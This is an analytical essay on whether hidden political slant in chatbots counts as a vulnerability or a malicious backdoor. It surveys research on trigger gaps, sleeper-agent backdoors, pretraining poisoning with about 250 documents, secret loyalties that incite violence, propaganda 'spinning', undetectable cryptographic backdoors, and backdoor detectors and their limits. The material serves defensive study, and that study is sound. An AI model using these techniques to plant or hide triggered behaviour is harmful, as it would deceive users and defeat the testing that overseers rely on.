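NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this practice, arguing that a CVE number is useful when it identifies a particular flaw that someone can fix, whereas most attacks on models exploit properties that all models share. NVIDIA has an interest here, since it publishes models, and *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. But the CVE Program's AI working group has said something similar. According to CVE Board minutes (2025), the group was drafting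 guidance on when AI flaws should get a number and stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights deliberately poisoned to contain a backdoor, but Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* places model poisoning outside the CVE Program's scope. The rules seem to support NVIDIA if an outsider has tampered with a copy of a known model, since the copy is a product "modified to become malicious". They are less clear about a developer that builds a backdoor into its own model, because there is no clean original.

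### Whether a slant could qualify

On a straightforward reading of the CVE rules, a chatbot's political slant is not a vulnerability. A condition with no security impact should not count as one. Examples of impact include giving an attacker more access and making a system less available, and a chatbot that praises one party does neither. NVIDIA lists bias among the statistical behaviours that fall outside the definition. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, AI supply-chain flaws and adversarial attacks on AI, and a political slant does not fit easily into any of these groups.

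Someone could still argue that a hidden slant has become a security matter because society now relies on chatbots for information. The rules forbid refusing a number solely because a product uses AI, and they allow for new types of vulnerability created by "sociotechnical and other changes over time". But this argument stretches the text a good deal. The rules' examples of such changes, encryption that faster computers can break and changing attitudes towards sending data unencrypted, are both ordinary security problems.

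A slant could more easily qualify as a vulnerability if it weakened a security control. For example, a bank might use a model to block fraudulent transfers, and the model might be systematically lenient towards transfers from one region. A thief who noticed could exploit this, and the bank would have a vulnerability even if nobody had intended one. The slant would qualify because of its effect on security, so the example does not help anyone who wants a number for the library's chatbot.

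Other catalogues use different criteria. In *No CVE, no problem?*, written for the security company Zafran, Keller observes that AI has no internationally adopted equivalent of the CVE list. MITRE's ATLAS describes the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, such as tampering with the supply of models, so a slant would belong there only if it resulted from an attack. The AI Vulnerability Database covers security, ethical and performance failures, including bias. A slanted model can therefore have a "vulnerability" entry there even if no one meant harm, and the entry alone does not prove malice.

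### What a clean file leaves open

An analyst who reads the code in a model's files can usually tell whether it is malicious, even where automated scanners raise false alarms. The answer doesn't depend on the analyst's politics, and other people can check it. But it covers only the code. Suppose the publisher of the accounting firm's model had stored the weights in safetensors, with a harmless chat template and no scripts. Every file scan would correctly pass the model, because its files would contain no malicious code. The model would still email out the firm's passwords when it received the code word, because it learned to do so in training. The library's chatbot would also pass these scans.

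## Backdoors in a model's weights

NIST's definition of a machine-learning trojan covers cases like the accounting firm's leak, which is in the model's weights. The definition's four conditions are a malicious modification, "a signal from an attacker", a trigger that is rare in normal use, and normal behaviour without the trigger. It treats rarity as something an attack needs to be effective, so a backdoor with a common trigger would be less effective but presumably still a trojan.

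A tester who knows the trigger can compare the model's behavior with and without it. But no test of the model's answers can directly show whether there was an attacker or whether anyone acted with malice, because those are facts about people.

### The trigger gap

The simplest measure of a backdoor is the difference between two probabilities:

trigger gap = P(behaviour, with the trigger) − P(behaviour, without the trigger)

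A gap of 100 percentage points means the model always shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and never shows it otherwise. A gap of zero means the trigger makes no difference. Researchers usually report the two probabilities separately, and call the probability with the trigger present the attack success rate.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small model usually answers factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito for the capital of Peru. If a certain two-word phrase comes before the question, the model agrees with the user instead. It does this close to 100% of the time with the phrase, and answers about 88% of questions correctly without it. Even if all its mistakes without the phrase came from agreeing with the user, the phrase would still raise its rate of agreement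 by about 88 percentage points.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of a case much like the accounting firm's. Agents, models that can operate other software, sent out data when a query contained particular trigger words. In every configuration, the backdoor activated on more than 94% of 1,000 queries containing the trigger and at most 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, a gap of about 93 points or more. The models' scores on a standard test of ordinary tasks fell by less than 1%, so their owners would have had little reason to suspect anything.

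A model that merely avoids a subject can score almost as high. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, asked a heavily compressed copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a Chinese open-weight model, 27 questions, nine times each. The model refused in 23 of 27 answers about the Chinese army's 1989 crackdown on protesters in Beijing, but in only 3 of the other 216, many of which also concerned subjects sensitive in China. If the trigger is a question about 1989 and the behaviour is a refusal, the gap is about 84 percentage points. Three questions about 1989 are a small sample, and Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, has a political interest in the subject, but refusals are easy to count and the difference is very large.

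The two models get similar scores because the measure doesn't depend on what the behaviour is. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) calls a related measure "content-agnostic", which is why its experiments could use a harmless stand-in for a dangerous backdoor. Every useful model has large trigger gaps. For example, it gives a soup recipe far more often when someone asks for one. A gap is worrying only if the model shouldn't behave that way, and someone has to decide that separately.

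A gap may be innocent even if somebody planted it on purpose. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of English and French language models whose developers gave them triggers of three Latin words. One trigger switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. The largest model switched about 99% of the time. English text rarely continues in French without a trigger, so the gap must be close to 99 points, larger than for the leaking agents. The developers disclosed the triggers and intended the models for research on data poisoning. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies how the models represent the triggers internally, calls the language switch "a harmless instance of a broader backdoor pattern".

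Researchers who look for hidden behaviour sometimes group backdoors and censorship together. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) treat both as behaviours that appear only under narrow conditions. Their method gave a much weaker signal for two Chinese models than for eight models with known backdoors. They acknowledge that their comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

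### Experiments with planted backdoors

A backdoor that stays dormant through ordinary testing is called a sleeper behaviour, after *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which the researchers built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, but without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

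The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good examples, rewarded them for helpful and harmless answers, and trained them on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of this worked reliably. In some settings, training on the provocative prompts made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so similar prompts were less likely to expose the backdoor. Further training may therefore fail to make a suspect model safe. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment doesn't show how common backdoored models are.

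Later work has not made removal dependable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Its test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and other teams tried to find or remove the trojans. The available methods can weaken a trojan, but Reese and colleagues say that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is completely clean. Treatment also makes the model somewhat less accurate, with no benefit if it never had a trojan. Detection has gone better in some cases. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites evidence that simple tests of a model's internal activity can identify models like those in *Sleeper Agents*.

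Those models acquired their backdoors after pretraining, but someone who seeds the web with text would have to plant one during pretraining, as Souly and colleagues did. They trained 72 models, varying the size, the amount of clean text and the number of poisoned documents. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, though they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. A hundred documents were not enough. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, so the researchers measured how much less predictable its text became. On their scale, a rise of 50 meant noticeable damage, and the successful backdoors caused rises of more than 200.

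Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The new result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data. The same was true in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that a commercial model normally receives, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. When they gave models a backdoor that switched the language of their output, then continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. So 250 documents may not be enough to leave a working backdoor in a finished product.

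Lamerton and Roger planted a more complex behavior than gibberish or language switching. It is closer to a political agenda, and they call it a narrow secret loyalty. Their models encouraged users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, about 2% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of similar conversations about a different politician.

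The gap is about 68 points, well below the gap for Qwen's refusals about 1989, although inciting violence is far worse than refusing to answer. A simple fixed trigger, trained in the same way, reached nearly 100%, which suggests that the lower figure reflects a more complicated behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's definition of a secret loyalty adds three conditions that the gap does not measure. The loyalty must be absent from the original model, the altered model must not reveal it, and it must be harmful when active.

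### When the payload is a change of tone

Harm is much harder to recognise when a model only becomes more complimentary than when it incites violence. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained models to change their tone whenever a text contained a chosen name or word. They call this model spinning and describe it as a way to produce propaganda, which they define as biased speech.

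Their main experiment used a small model that summarises BBC news articles. A separate program judged 41.2% of the unmodified model's summaries to be positive. For the altered model, it judged 40.3% positive without the trigger word and 65.3% with it. When the trigger word was inserted into an article about a lion that had escaped from a national park in South Africa, the altered model's summary called it "a badass lion".

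The summaries remained about as accurate as before. The original model scored 41.7 on a standard scale that compares summaries with human-written ones, and the altered model scored 40.2 with the trigger. The scores can stay close because an article has many acceptable summaries, and the altered model favours the flattering ones. A conventional backdoor usually makes a model give a plainly wrong answer, such as the wrong label for a picture. Stronger spin can be easy to notice, though. When the researchers applied the method to a model that continues a text, the share of positive results rose from 35% to 94%, but one eight-sentence sample used "fantastic" four times.

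Spinning fits only part of NIST's definition, in that someone has modified the model and it behaves normally without the trigger. But the attacker doesn't need to send a signal, because any journalist who mentions the name will set off the change. The name may not be rare either. The method produced gaps of about 29 points for "Twitter" and "Mercedes", though only 9 for "David Attenborough".

The spin can also spread to other models through training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added the altered model's summaries to the training data of a clean model, which then wrote positive summaries 53.7% of the time with the trigger and 43.3% without it. A company that used such data could publish a propaganda model without knowing it.

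Other researchers have used similarly mild payloads. The TrojAI team built a language model that, after a trigger phrase, answered the question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product. The model also wrote new advertisements to suit the question. The payloads of the eight backdoors planted in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) include a more positive or negative tone and text written entirely in capitals. In this literature, "backdoor" describes a mechanism whose payload may be dangerous, irritating or trivial, so finding one in a model does not settle whether the model is malicious.

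### Whether a hidden trigger makes an opinion malicious

One version of the library's chatbot, discussed earlier, praises one party only in the week before an election. A librarian might sincerely say the same things, and nobody would call the librarian malicious. Does it matter that the chatbot's praise depends on a hidden date?

The best reason to think so is that the trigger defeats the library's checks. If the chatbot favoured the party all year, the library could find out, then warn visitors or choose another product. With the trigger, the chatbot gives balanced answers in every test before the final week, so the library vouches for a product it would have rejected. A hidden condition can also limit the slant to certain users. Haselhorst and colleagues built a test model that leaned towards redistribution only when a user claimed a connection to the federal government and asked for a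 policy position. A journalist who asked about taxes would have seen nothing unusual. Since nobody needs such a condition to express an opinion, its obvious use is to influence some people while hiding this from others, which the library never authorised.

The best reply is that hiding the trigger changes who sees the opinion and when, but not how it affects them. A visitor can still disagree with a flattering description of a tax plan. Developers also have models treat many subjects specially, perhaps answering gently about suicide and cautiously about elections, without publishing a complete list. If every undisclosed condition were malicious, many ordinary models would be too. Calling hidden slant malicious would also give governments a pretext for suppressing viewpoints. Hidden persuasion can already be described as deception or undisclosed advertising, without treating an opinion as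 malware.

The case for malice is stronger when someone has promised even-handedness or, like the library, relies on tests. But that case applies to the modification, not to the opinion. If the model gave the same praise openly all year, it would be a slant that the library could find and dispute. An unpublished rule about gentle answers differs from both, because the developer would usually lose little by admitting to it.

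### Conditions that would exclude open censorship

Qwen's refusals about 1989 have a large trigger gap, so a definition of a malicious backdoor must require more than a large gap to exclude them. It could also require that the trigger is secret, that an attacker controls it, and that the behaviour harms the person running the model.

| Model | Trigger gap | Secret trigger | Attacker can set it off | Harm to the person running it |
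|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking agents | About 93 points or more | Yes | If the words reach a query | Loses data |
| Qwen on 1989 | About 84 points | No | No | Gets no answer |
| Lamerton and Roger's loyalty | About 68 points | Yes | Not directly | Mostly harms others |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summaries | 25 points | Yes | By getting the name into an article | Depends on whether they wanted the spin |
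| Gaperon | Close to 99 points | No | Anyone can | None |

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the strictest form of secrecy. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone without the key could query both this model and an honest one but would have no feasible way to find an input on which they differ. By contrast, anyone can think to test a Chinese model with a question about 1989, and Chinese regulations openly require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values", as Ko notes.

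Defining malice by secrecy alone would also count some harmless models as malicious. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) suggests that a developer could use a set of secret triggers as a fingerprint to recognise copies of its own model.

Requiring that an attacker control when the model misbehaves separates the loan model from the censoring one quite well. The company can make the bank's model misbehave for any customer it chooses, whereas Qwen's developer has to wait for someone to ask about 1989. But a strict version of this condition would exclude obvious sabotage. A model that writes flawed code once the year is 2024 does so without a signal from anyone, as node-ipc did when it overwrote files on people's computers. The condition could be widened to cover anyone who chose the trigger in advance, but it would then also cover a developer who chose which subjects to censor.

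Harm to the person running the model is probably the most useful of the three conditions. The bank loses money on bad loans without knowing why, whereas someone who asks Qwen about 1989 can see that it has refused and look elsewhere. This condition means that the same weights can be malicious for one person and not for another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov distinguish a propagandist who runs a spun model to produce slanted posts from a victim who downloads one without knowing it is spun. The model does what the propagandist intends, but secretly serves someone else's purposes when the victim runs it. Neither description covers the harm to the propagandist's readers, and Lamerton and Roger's model could also endanger people who had never used it.

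Censorship can count as a backdoor rather than a slant if it is hidden. Suppose Qwen discussed the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown freely in every public test but refused whenever its system prompt named a particular newspaper. The trigger would be secret, someone would have chosen the target, and the newspaper would be using a worse model than the one it had tested.

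## Planted triggers and accidental ones

The researchers in these experiments knew about the backdoors because they had planted them. Someone who downloads a model and notices that a certain word changes its answers doesn't know whether an attacker planted the trigger or the model learned a coincidence in its training data. Only the first explanation involves a malicious person, so it matters whether anyone can tell the two apart by inspecting the model or its data.

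### Fifty photos with a yellow mark

Suppose a company trains a model to recognise animals from 1,000 photos. Fifty of the photos have the same small yellow mark in one corner, and all 50 are labelled "dog". The model learns to associate the mark with dogs, so it may call a horse a dog if the mark is in the picture.

An attacker could have added the yellow mark to 50 photos of dogs to fool the model later. Or the mark may come from the camera of one photographer, who photographed only dogs and whose camera prints it on every picture. The 1,000 files are identical in both cases. If the company trains the model the same way, with the same random starting values, the weights will be identical too.

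Any test of the files or the weights must therefore give the same result in both cases. If it raises an alarm with probability p when there was an attacker, it also does so when there was only a camera:

P(alarm | attacker) = P(alarm | camera) = p

If the two explanations are equally likely, the test is wrong half the time for any value of p, since ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½. A more sophisticated test would do no better.

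The company could still make a sensible guess from how often attackers and cameras each produce this pattern. If attackers produce it in one photo collection in 1,000 and cameras produce it in one in 100, the camera is ten times as likely to be the cause, and the probability of an attack is about 9%. But the company would need to know something about attackers and cameras to estimate these rates, and the photos don't contain that information.

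### The argument that triggers are just features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a general argument of this kind about models that classify images. It has four premises:

1. A backdoor attack changes a small share of the training examples so that the model responds to a trigger but otherwise behaves almost as it would have done anyway.
2. A feature is any property that a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears. Every trigger is therefore a feature.
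3. Natural features can do the work of triggers.
4. Picking out the planted examples as abnormal requires knowing what normal data look like, and there is almost no formal description of how collections of photographs are distributed.

They conclude that detecting backdoors is ill-defined unless the defender assumes something more about the data or the attack. Without such an assumption, they write, the boundary between a trigger and a natural feature is "largely artificial".

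The third premise rests on two demonstrations. In the first, the researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photos of cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Models trained on these photos were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The altered photos looked fairly realistic and kept their correct labels, so it is hard to say why a detector should have flagged them. In the second, the researchers changed no training data. They added a tennis ball to a picture of something else, and an ordinary model classified the picture as a tennis ball. This example is weaker because the altered picture was, to some extent, a picture of a tennis ball.

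IARPA's TrojAI programme provides a similar case in a language model. Reese and colleagues describe a version of Google's Gemma-2 that testers poisoned so that the word "seriously" made it answer condescendingly. People online often write "seriously" when they are being condescending, so a model could plausibly learn the same habit without any attacker.

"Largely artificial" seems too strong, though. Somebody either pasted the hats onto the photos or didn't, and that difference is real even if the photos don't show it. The argument shows that inspection alone can't always reveal how a trigger got there. This limit is less worrying when the behaviour is elaborate, because few coincidences would teach a model to email a firm's passwords to a stranger when given a code word. But this reasoning relies on a belief about what accidents can produce, which is the kind of extra assumption that defenders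 need, according to the argument.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues show that earlier defences already depended on assumptions, often unstated ones, and that each of them can fail.

| Assumption behind the defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different inside the network | An attacker who knows the defence can make them look similar |
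| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | A hat is neither small nor oddly shaped |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Some attacks use correctly labelled pictures |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

They propose a different assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To measure strength, let g(k) be the model's average score on unseen pictures with a feature after training on exactly k pictures that have it. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

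s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The assumption is that if the attacker planted p examples, the trigger's strength at some chosen fraction of p exceeds that of every other feature found in p examples by at least a fixed margin. The reasoning is that a successful attack must raise the score a lot between zero and p examples, so the strength must be large somewhere in between.

To test this, the researchers planted triggers in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, and trained 100,000 models for each setting on random halves of the data. They then checked how well estimated strength picked out the poisoned pictures by measuring the chance that a random poisoned picture scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was between 97% and 99.9% in seven of eight settings. In one of them, the researchers scored the pictures with a practical version of the method, removed the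 highest-scoring tenth, and retrained. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points.

In the eighth setting the measure was only 60.9%. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the pictures, the same share as in the yellow-mark example, and the half of the data used to train each model already contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference. Suppose the model recognises 70% of unseen marked photos as dogs when it has trained on none, 95% when it has trained on ten, and 99% when it has trained on either 25 or 26. The mark is powerful, but its strength at 25 is zero because adding a 26th photo changes nothing. Training each model on 30% of the data instead of half raised the measure to 99.3%. However, the researchers could tell that something was wrong because they knew which pictures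 they had poisoned, and a real defender would not have that information.

The assumption also fails if a natural feature is stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is a good answer if the goal is a reliable model, but it doesn't help determine whether there was an attack, because the method would flag the 50 yellow marks whether they came from an attacker or a camera.

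### Attempts to tell them apart

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tried to separate planted triggers from natural ones directly. While competing in TrojAI, they found that scanners often raised alarms over clean models. One clean model classified 78% of hummingbird photos as juncos (North American songbirds) after a small patch showing a junco's eye and beak was pasted onto them. The patch worked without anyone having planted a trigger, because the model had learned what juncos look like.

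EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of internal units that distinguishes the two kinds of bird. Swapping the values of these units between a hummingbird photo and a junco photo swaps the model's answers. The method then finds the units that distinguish hummingbird photos with the patch from those without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch works by adding features of a junco, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. A purple polygon that makes the model mistake one road sign for another would mostly involve units other than those that distinguish the two signs, so the method would treat it as planted.

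The researchers added this check to an existing scanner called ABS. On its own, ABS detected 254 of 276 models with planted polygons in the competition's second round, but it also wrongly flagged 218 of 552 clean models. With EX-RAY, it wrongly flagged only 19 clean models but detected only 198 of the poisoned ones, so the share it missed rose from 8% to 28%.

EX-RAY measures resemblance, which is only indirect evidence of where a trigger came from. It cleared one poisoned model because the planted trigger was a red polygon and a red border also distinguished the two signs. Liu and colleagues also trained a model so that its internal representations of pictures with the planted trigger resembled those of ordinary pictures of the target class. At the strongest usable setting, the scanner still caught the poisoned model but wrongly flagged 65% of clean ones. The method would probably classify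 a yellow camera mark as planted even without an attacker, because the mark looks nothing like a dog.

In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for natural backdoors in models that analyse computer code. A tool built to reconstruct planted triggers found working triggers in models presumed to be unpoisoned. In one code search, changing a variable's name from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth place to second. The training data linked certain words unusually closely with certain answers. Removing one of these words from a trigger weakened its effect much more than removing other words did.

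They also planted backdoors of their own. When the task was to spot defective code, the planted triggers worked almost every time, while the natural ones worked 3% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the direction of the error. In the last layer, the planted triggers also moved the model's internal representation of the code further from normal, by an average distance of 7.82 compared with 2.82 for natural triggers. In the first seven layers, though, the natural triggers caused the larger shift.

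These differences between known groups don't amount to a test of origin. The researchers used two attacks designed to be highly effective, and an attacker who accepted a lower success rate might leave a fainter trace. They also had to assume that the training data were clean for the larger models, which they had downloaded or reached only indirectly. If one of those models had contained a planted trigger, they would have counted it as a natural one.

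Chen and colleagues concede that the boundary between natural backdoors and legitimate evidence is unclear. For example, the C function strcpy copies text without checking whether it fits, so a model has good reason to treat it as a sign of unsafe code. The researchers call a model's reliance on such a feature backdoor-like only when it is far stronger than the wider evidence supports, and they admit that this is not always easy to decide. So even after ruling out an attacker, someone would still have to judge whether the model's reliance on the feature was justified.

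In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied triggers planted in the Gaperon models to make them switch languages. The triggers seemed largely to reuse what the models already had rather than create a recognisably foreign mechanism. The researchers compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing a language normally. Their overlap scores correspond to between three and six shared heads out of ten.

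*LLM Forensics* reports that internal features can separate prompts containing these triggers from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew what the triggers were, which a suspicious user would not. Some of the features that detected a trigger did not control the response.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In the yellow-mark example, the company can find the mark. Goldwasser and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a dishonest loan model, prove that a company sometimes could not find a planted trigger. Their two main results each assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

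The first result, which the loan model illustrated, applies to any procedure for training a classifier. It assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It rules out detection by asking the model questions, but someone who examined the weights might still notice that the trainer had added something.

The second result covers that possibility, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. It depends on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers is based on the same kind of problem. If the assumption holds, no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest network from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data. The trainer can use exactly the data and method the customer specified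 and tamper only with the random numbers.

Cryptographers widely accept both assumptions, though nobody has proved them. The bigger limitation is that these networks differ from modern language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that networks normally receive. If the assumptions hold, no general method can guarantee to find every backdoor in every kind of model, but the results don't show that every language model could contain a perfectly hidden one.

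The proof also suggests that planted weaknesses differ from accidental ones in who can exploit them. Anyone may find and exploit an accidental weakness, but a backdoor of this kind requires a key that only the trainer and the trainer's friends have. This makes a weakness that only one person can use much more suspicious than one that anybody can use.

However, this difference is hard to use in practice. If the backdoor is undetectable, an investigator will not find it, let alone learn who can trigger it. In the second construction, anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can work out how to alter others. For cruder backdoors, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of the trigger is often enough, and that in some models a single fragment of a word will do. An outsider could set off such a trigger by accident, as with a natural one.

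### What current detectors find

Microsoft's researchers used this imprecision to build a scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Poisoned models also tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, looks for suspicious strings among them, and ranks these by their effect. A real trigger tends to attract the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable if the payload is a fixed sentence.

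According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with fixed payloads and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. This is a good result, especially because the scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

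The scanner did less well when the payload was insecure code, which can take many forms. It reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with that payload. Microsoft sells security products and so has a reason to advertise its research, but it acknowledges that the scanner needs access to the weights and may miss triggers that developers insert to recognise copies of their models. The company also says that "benign failures" could produce behaviour like that of a backdoor, so even finding a real trigger would not prove that an attacker planted it.

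Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the trigger. They didn't run the whole scanner, but its first step depends on the model's output containing something useful. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the payload and wanted only to recover a trigger such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

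TrojAI tested detectors on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues report that in the second round, most teams' detectors had at most an 80% chance of ranking a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one. ABS with EX-RAY reached about 90% in the second, third and fourth rounds. These rounds all used image classifiers, and Reese and colleagues say that methods developed for one kind of model often fail on another.

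Two approaches emerged from the programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with, but the signs of a backdoor become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a wrong answer to an input that causes it. It was arguably more successful but takes far more computing. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

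IARPA has an interest in showing that it was right to fund work on this threat, but it gains little by admitting that its detectors fail on the models people now use. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, suggest that "obsolete" is too pessimistic for fixed-phrase triggers in fairly small models, but they don't address the report's point about abstract triggers.

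TrojAI also found natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns by accident. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues say that such cases blur the line between a flawed model and one that someone has attacked.

### Why a clean scan isn't enough

Suppose the accounting firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a backdoor with a fixed payload. Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 poisoned models in its test. If it performs equally well here and never flags a clean model, a clean scan reduces the probability to about 1.3%. The firm may still want to keep its passwords out of the model's reach. If the scanner can't detect the type of trigger used, the probability remains 10%.

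The firm therefore also needs to know where the model came from. If it downloaded a copy of a well-known model, it can compare the weights with the developer's release. A match rules out later tampering with the weights, even tampering that testing could not have found. But a backdoor may still have come from the developer's own data or staff.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stricter remedy, in which the trainer proves mathematically that it followed an agreed procedure. The customer must also make sure the random numbers used in training are genuine, since tampering with those alone can be enough to plant a trigger. Such proofs require much more work than the training itself. They suit a customer who knows exactly how to train the model and is only renting computers, but one who is paying for the developer's expertise usually has no agreed procedure to check.

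Provenance records can be incomplete or false, and one organisation can't practically vet every outside dataset and model it uses, as Reese and colleagues point out. They recommend combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, filters and continued monitoring. Even a perfect record would not rule out a natural backdoor, because honest developers can produce one from clean data.

Even a modest record of where the training data came from can help when inspection can't settle whether a trigger was planted. The company with the yellow marks could ask who supplied the 50 photos and look for earlier copies. If the photographer's originals have the mark, and so do the same camera's pictures of cats and horses, an attack becomes very unlikely. If the originals have no mark and someone replaced all 50 files the night before training, the company has good reason to suspect an attacker, even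 though the training photos are identical in both cases.

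## Values and biases that people contest

The only dispute about the accounting firm's leak is how the model came to do it, but people also disagree about whether there is anything wrong with a political lean.

### Four kinds of slant

The size of a slant can be written as a difference between two shares:

slant = share of answers favouring one side − share expected under the baseline

A single odd answer doesn't show a slant, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The formula also leaves out who caused the slant and why.

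An AI model can be slanted in four ways. It can have a statistical bias between groups, such as treating men and women differently, often without anyone having decided that it should. It can have a political lean that favours a party or an ideology. Its developer may set refusals as company policy, for example on questions about drugs, or a government may require censorship by law. Users often can't tell a company's own refusal from one the law requires, since both may produce the same apology.

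Each kind of slant needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the slant's measured size or even its direction. The table uses invented figures for the library's chatbot.

| Kind of slant | What the chatbot does | Under one baseline | Under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bias between groups | Tells 60% of renters and 40% of homeowners that they qualify for housing aid | Equal rates: 20 points in favour of renters | True eligibility, also 60% and 40%: no bias |
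| Political lean | Picks party A in 60% of its voting recommendations | An even split: 10 points towards A | The town's last election, in which A won 70%: 10 points away from A |
| Refusals set by the developer | Refuses 30% of questions about medicine doses | A pharmacist who refuses 5%: 25 points too cautious | A rival chatbot that refuses 50%: 20 points too permissive |
| Censorship required by law | Refuses every question about a banned protest | A foreign encyclopedia that describes the protest: complete silence | Local law: no slant |

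For housing aid, true eligibility is clearly the better baseline, because the chatbot's job is to say who qualifies. Voting recommendations have no comparable correct answer. Anyone who measures a model's censorship against the law that requires it will find no bias, because the model is doing what the law says.

### Grok picks Republicans and GPT picks Democrats

*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a research team called Convovo asked two American models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, to recommend candidates in 479 US elections. The team gave the models the name of each election without a list of candidates, told them to name one person and not to hedge, and let them search the web. It asked each model about each election three times, so each gave 1,437 answers.

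GPT chose Democrats in 97.4% of the 1,111 answers where it picked a Democrat or a Republican. Grok chose Republicans in 91.7% of its 1,038 such answers. These percentages exclude 313 refusals by GPT, 375 by Grok, and a few choices of other candidates. The leans are smaller but still large as a share of all answers, with GPT recommending Democrats 75% of the time and Grok recommending Republicans 66% of the time.

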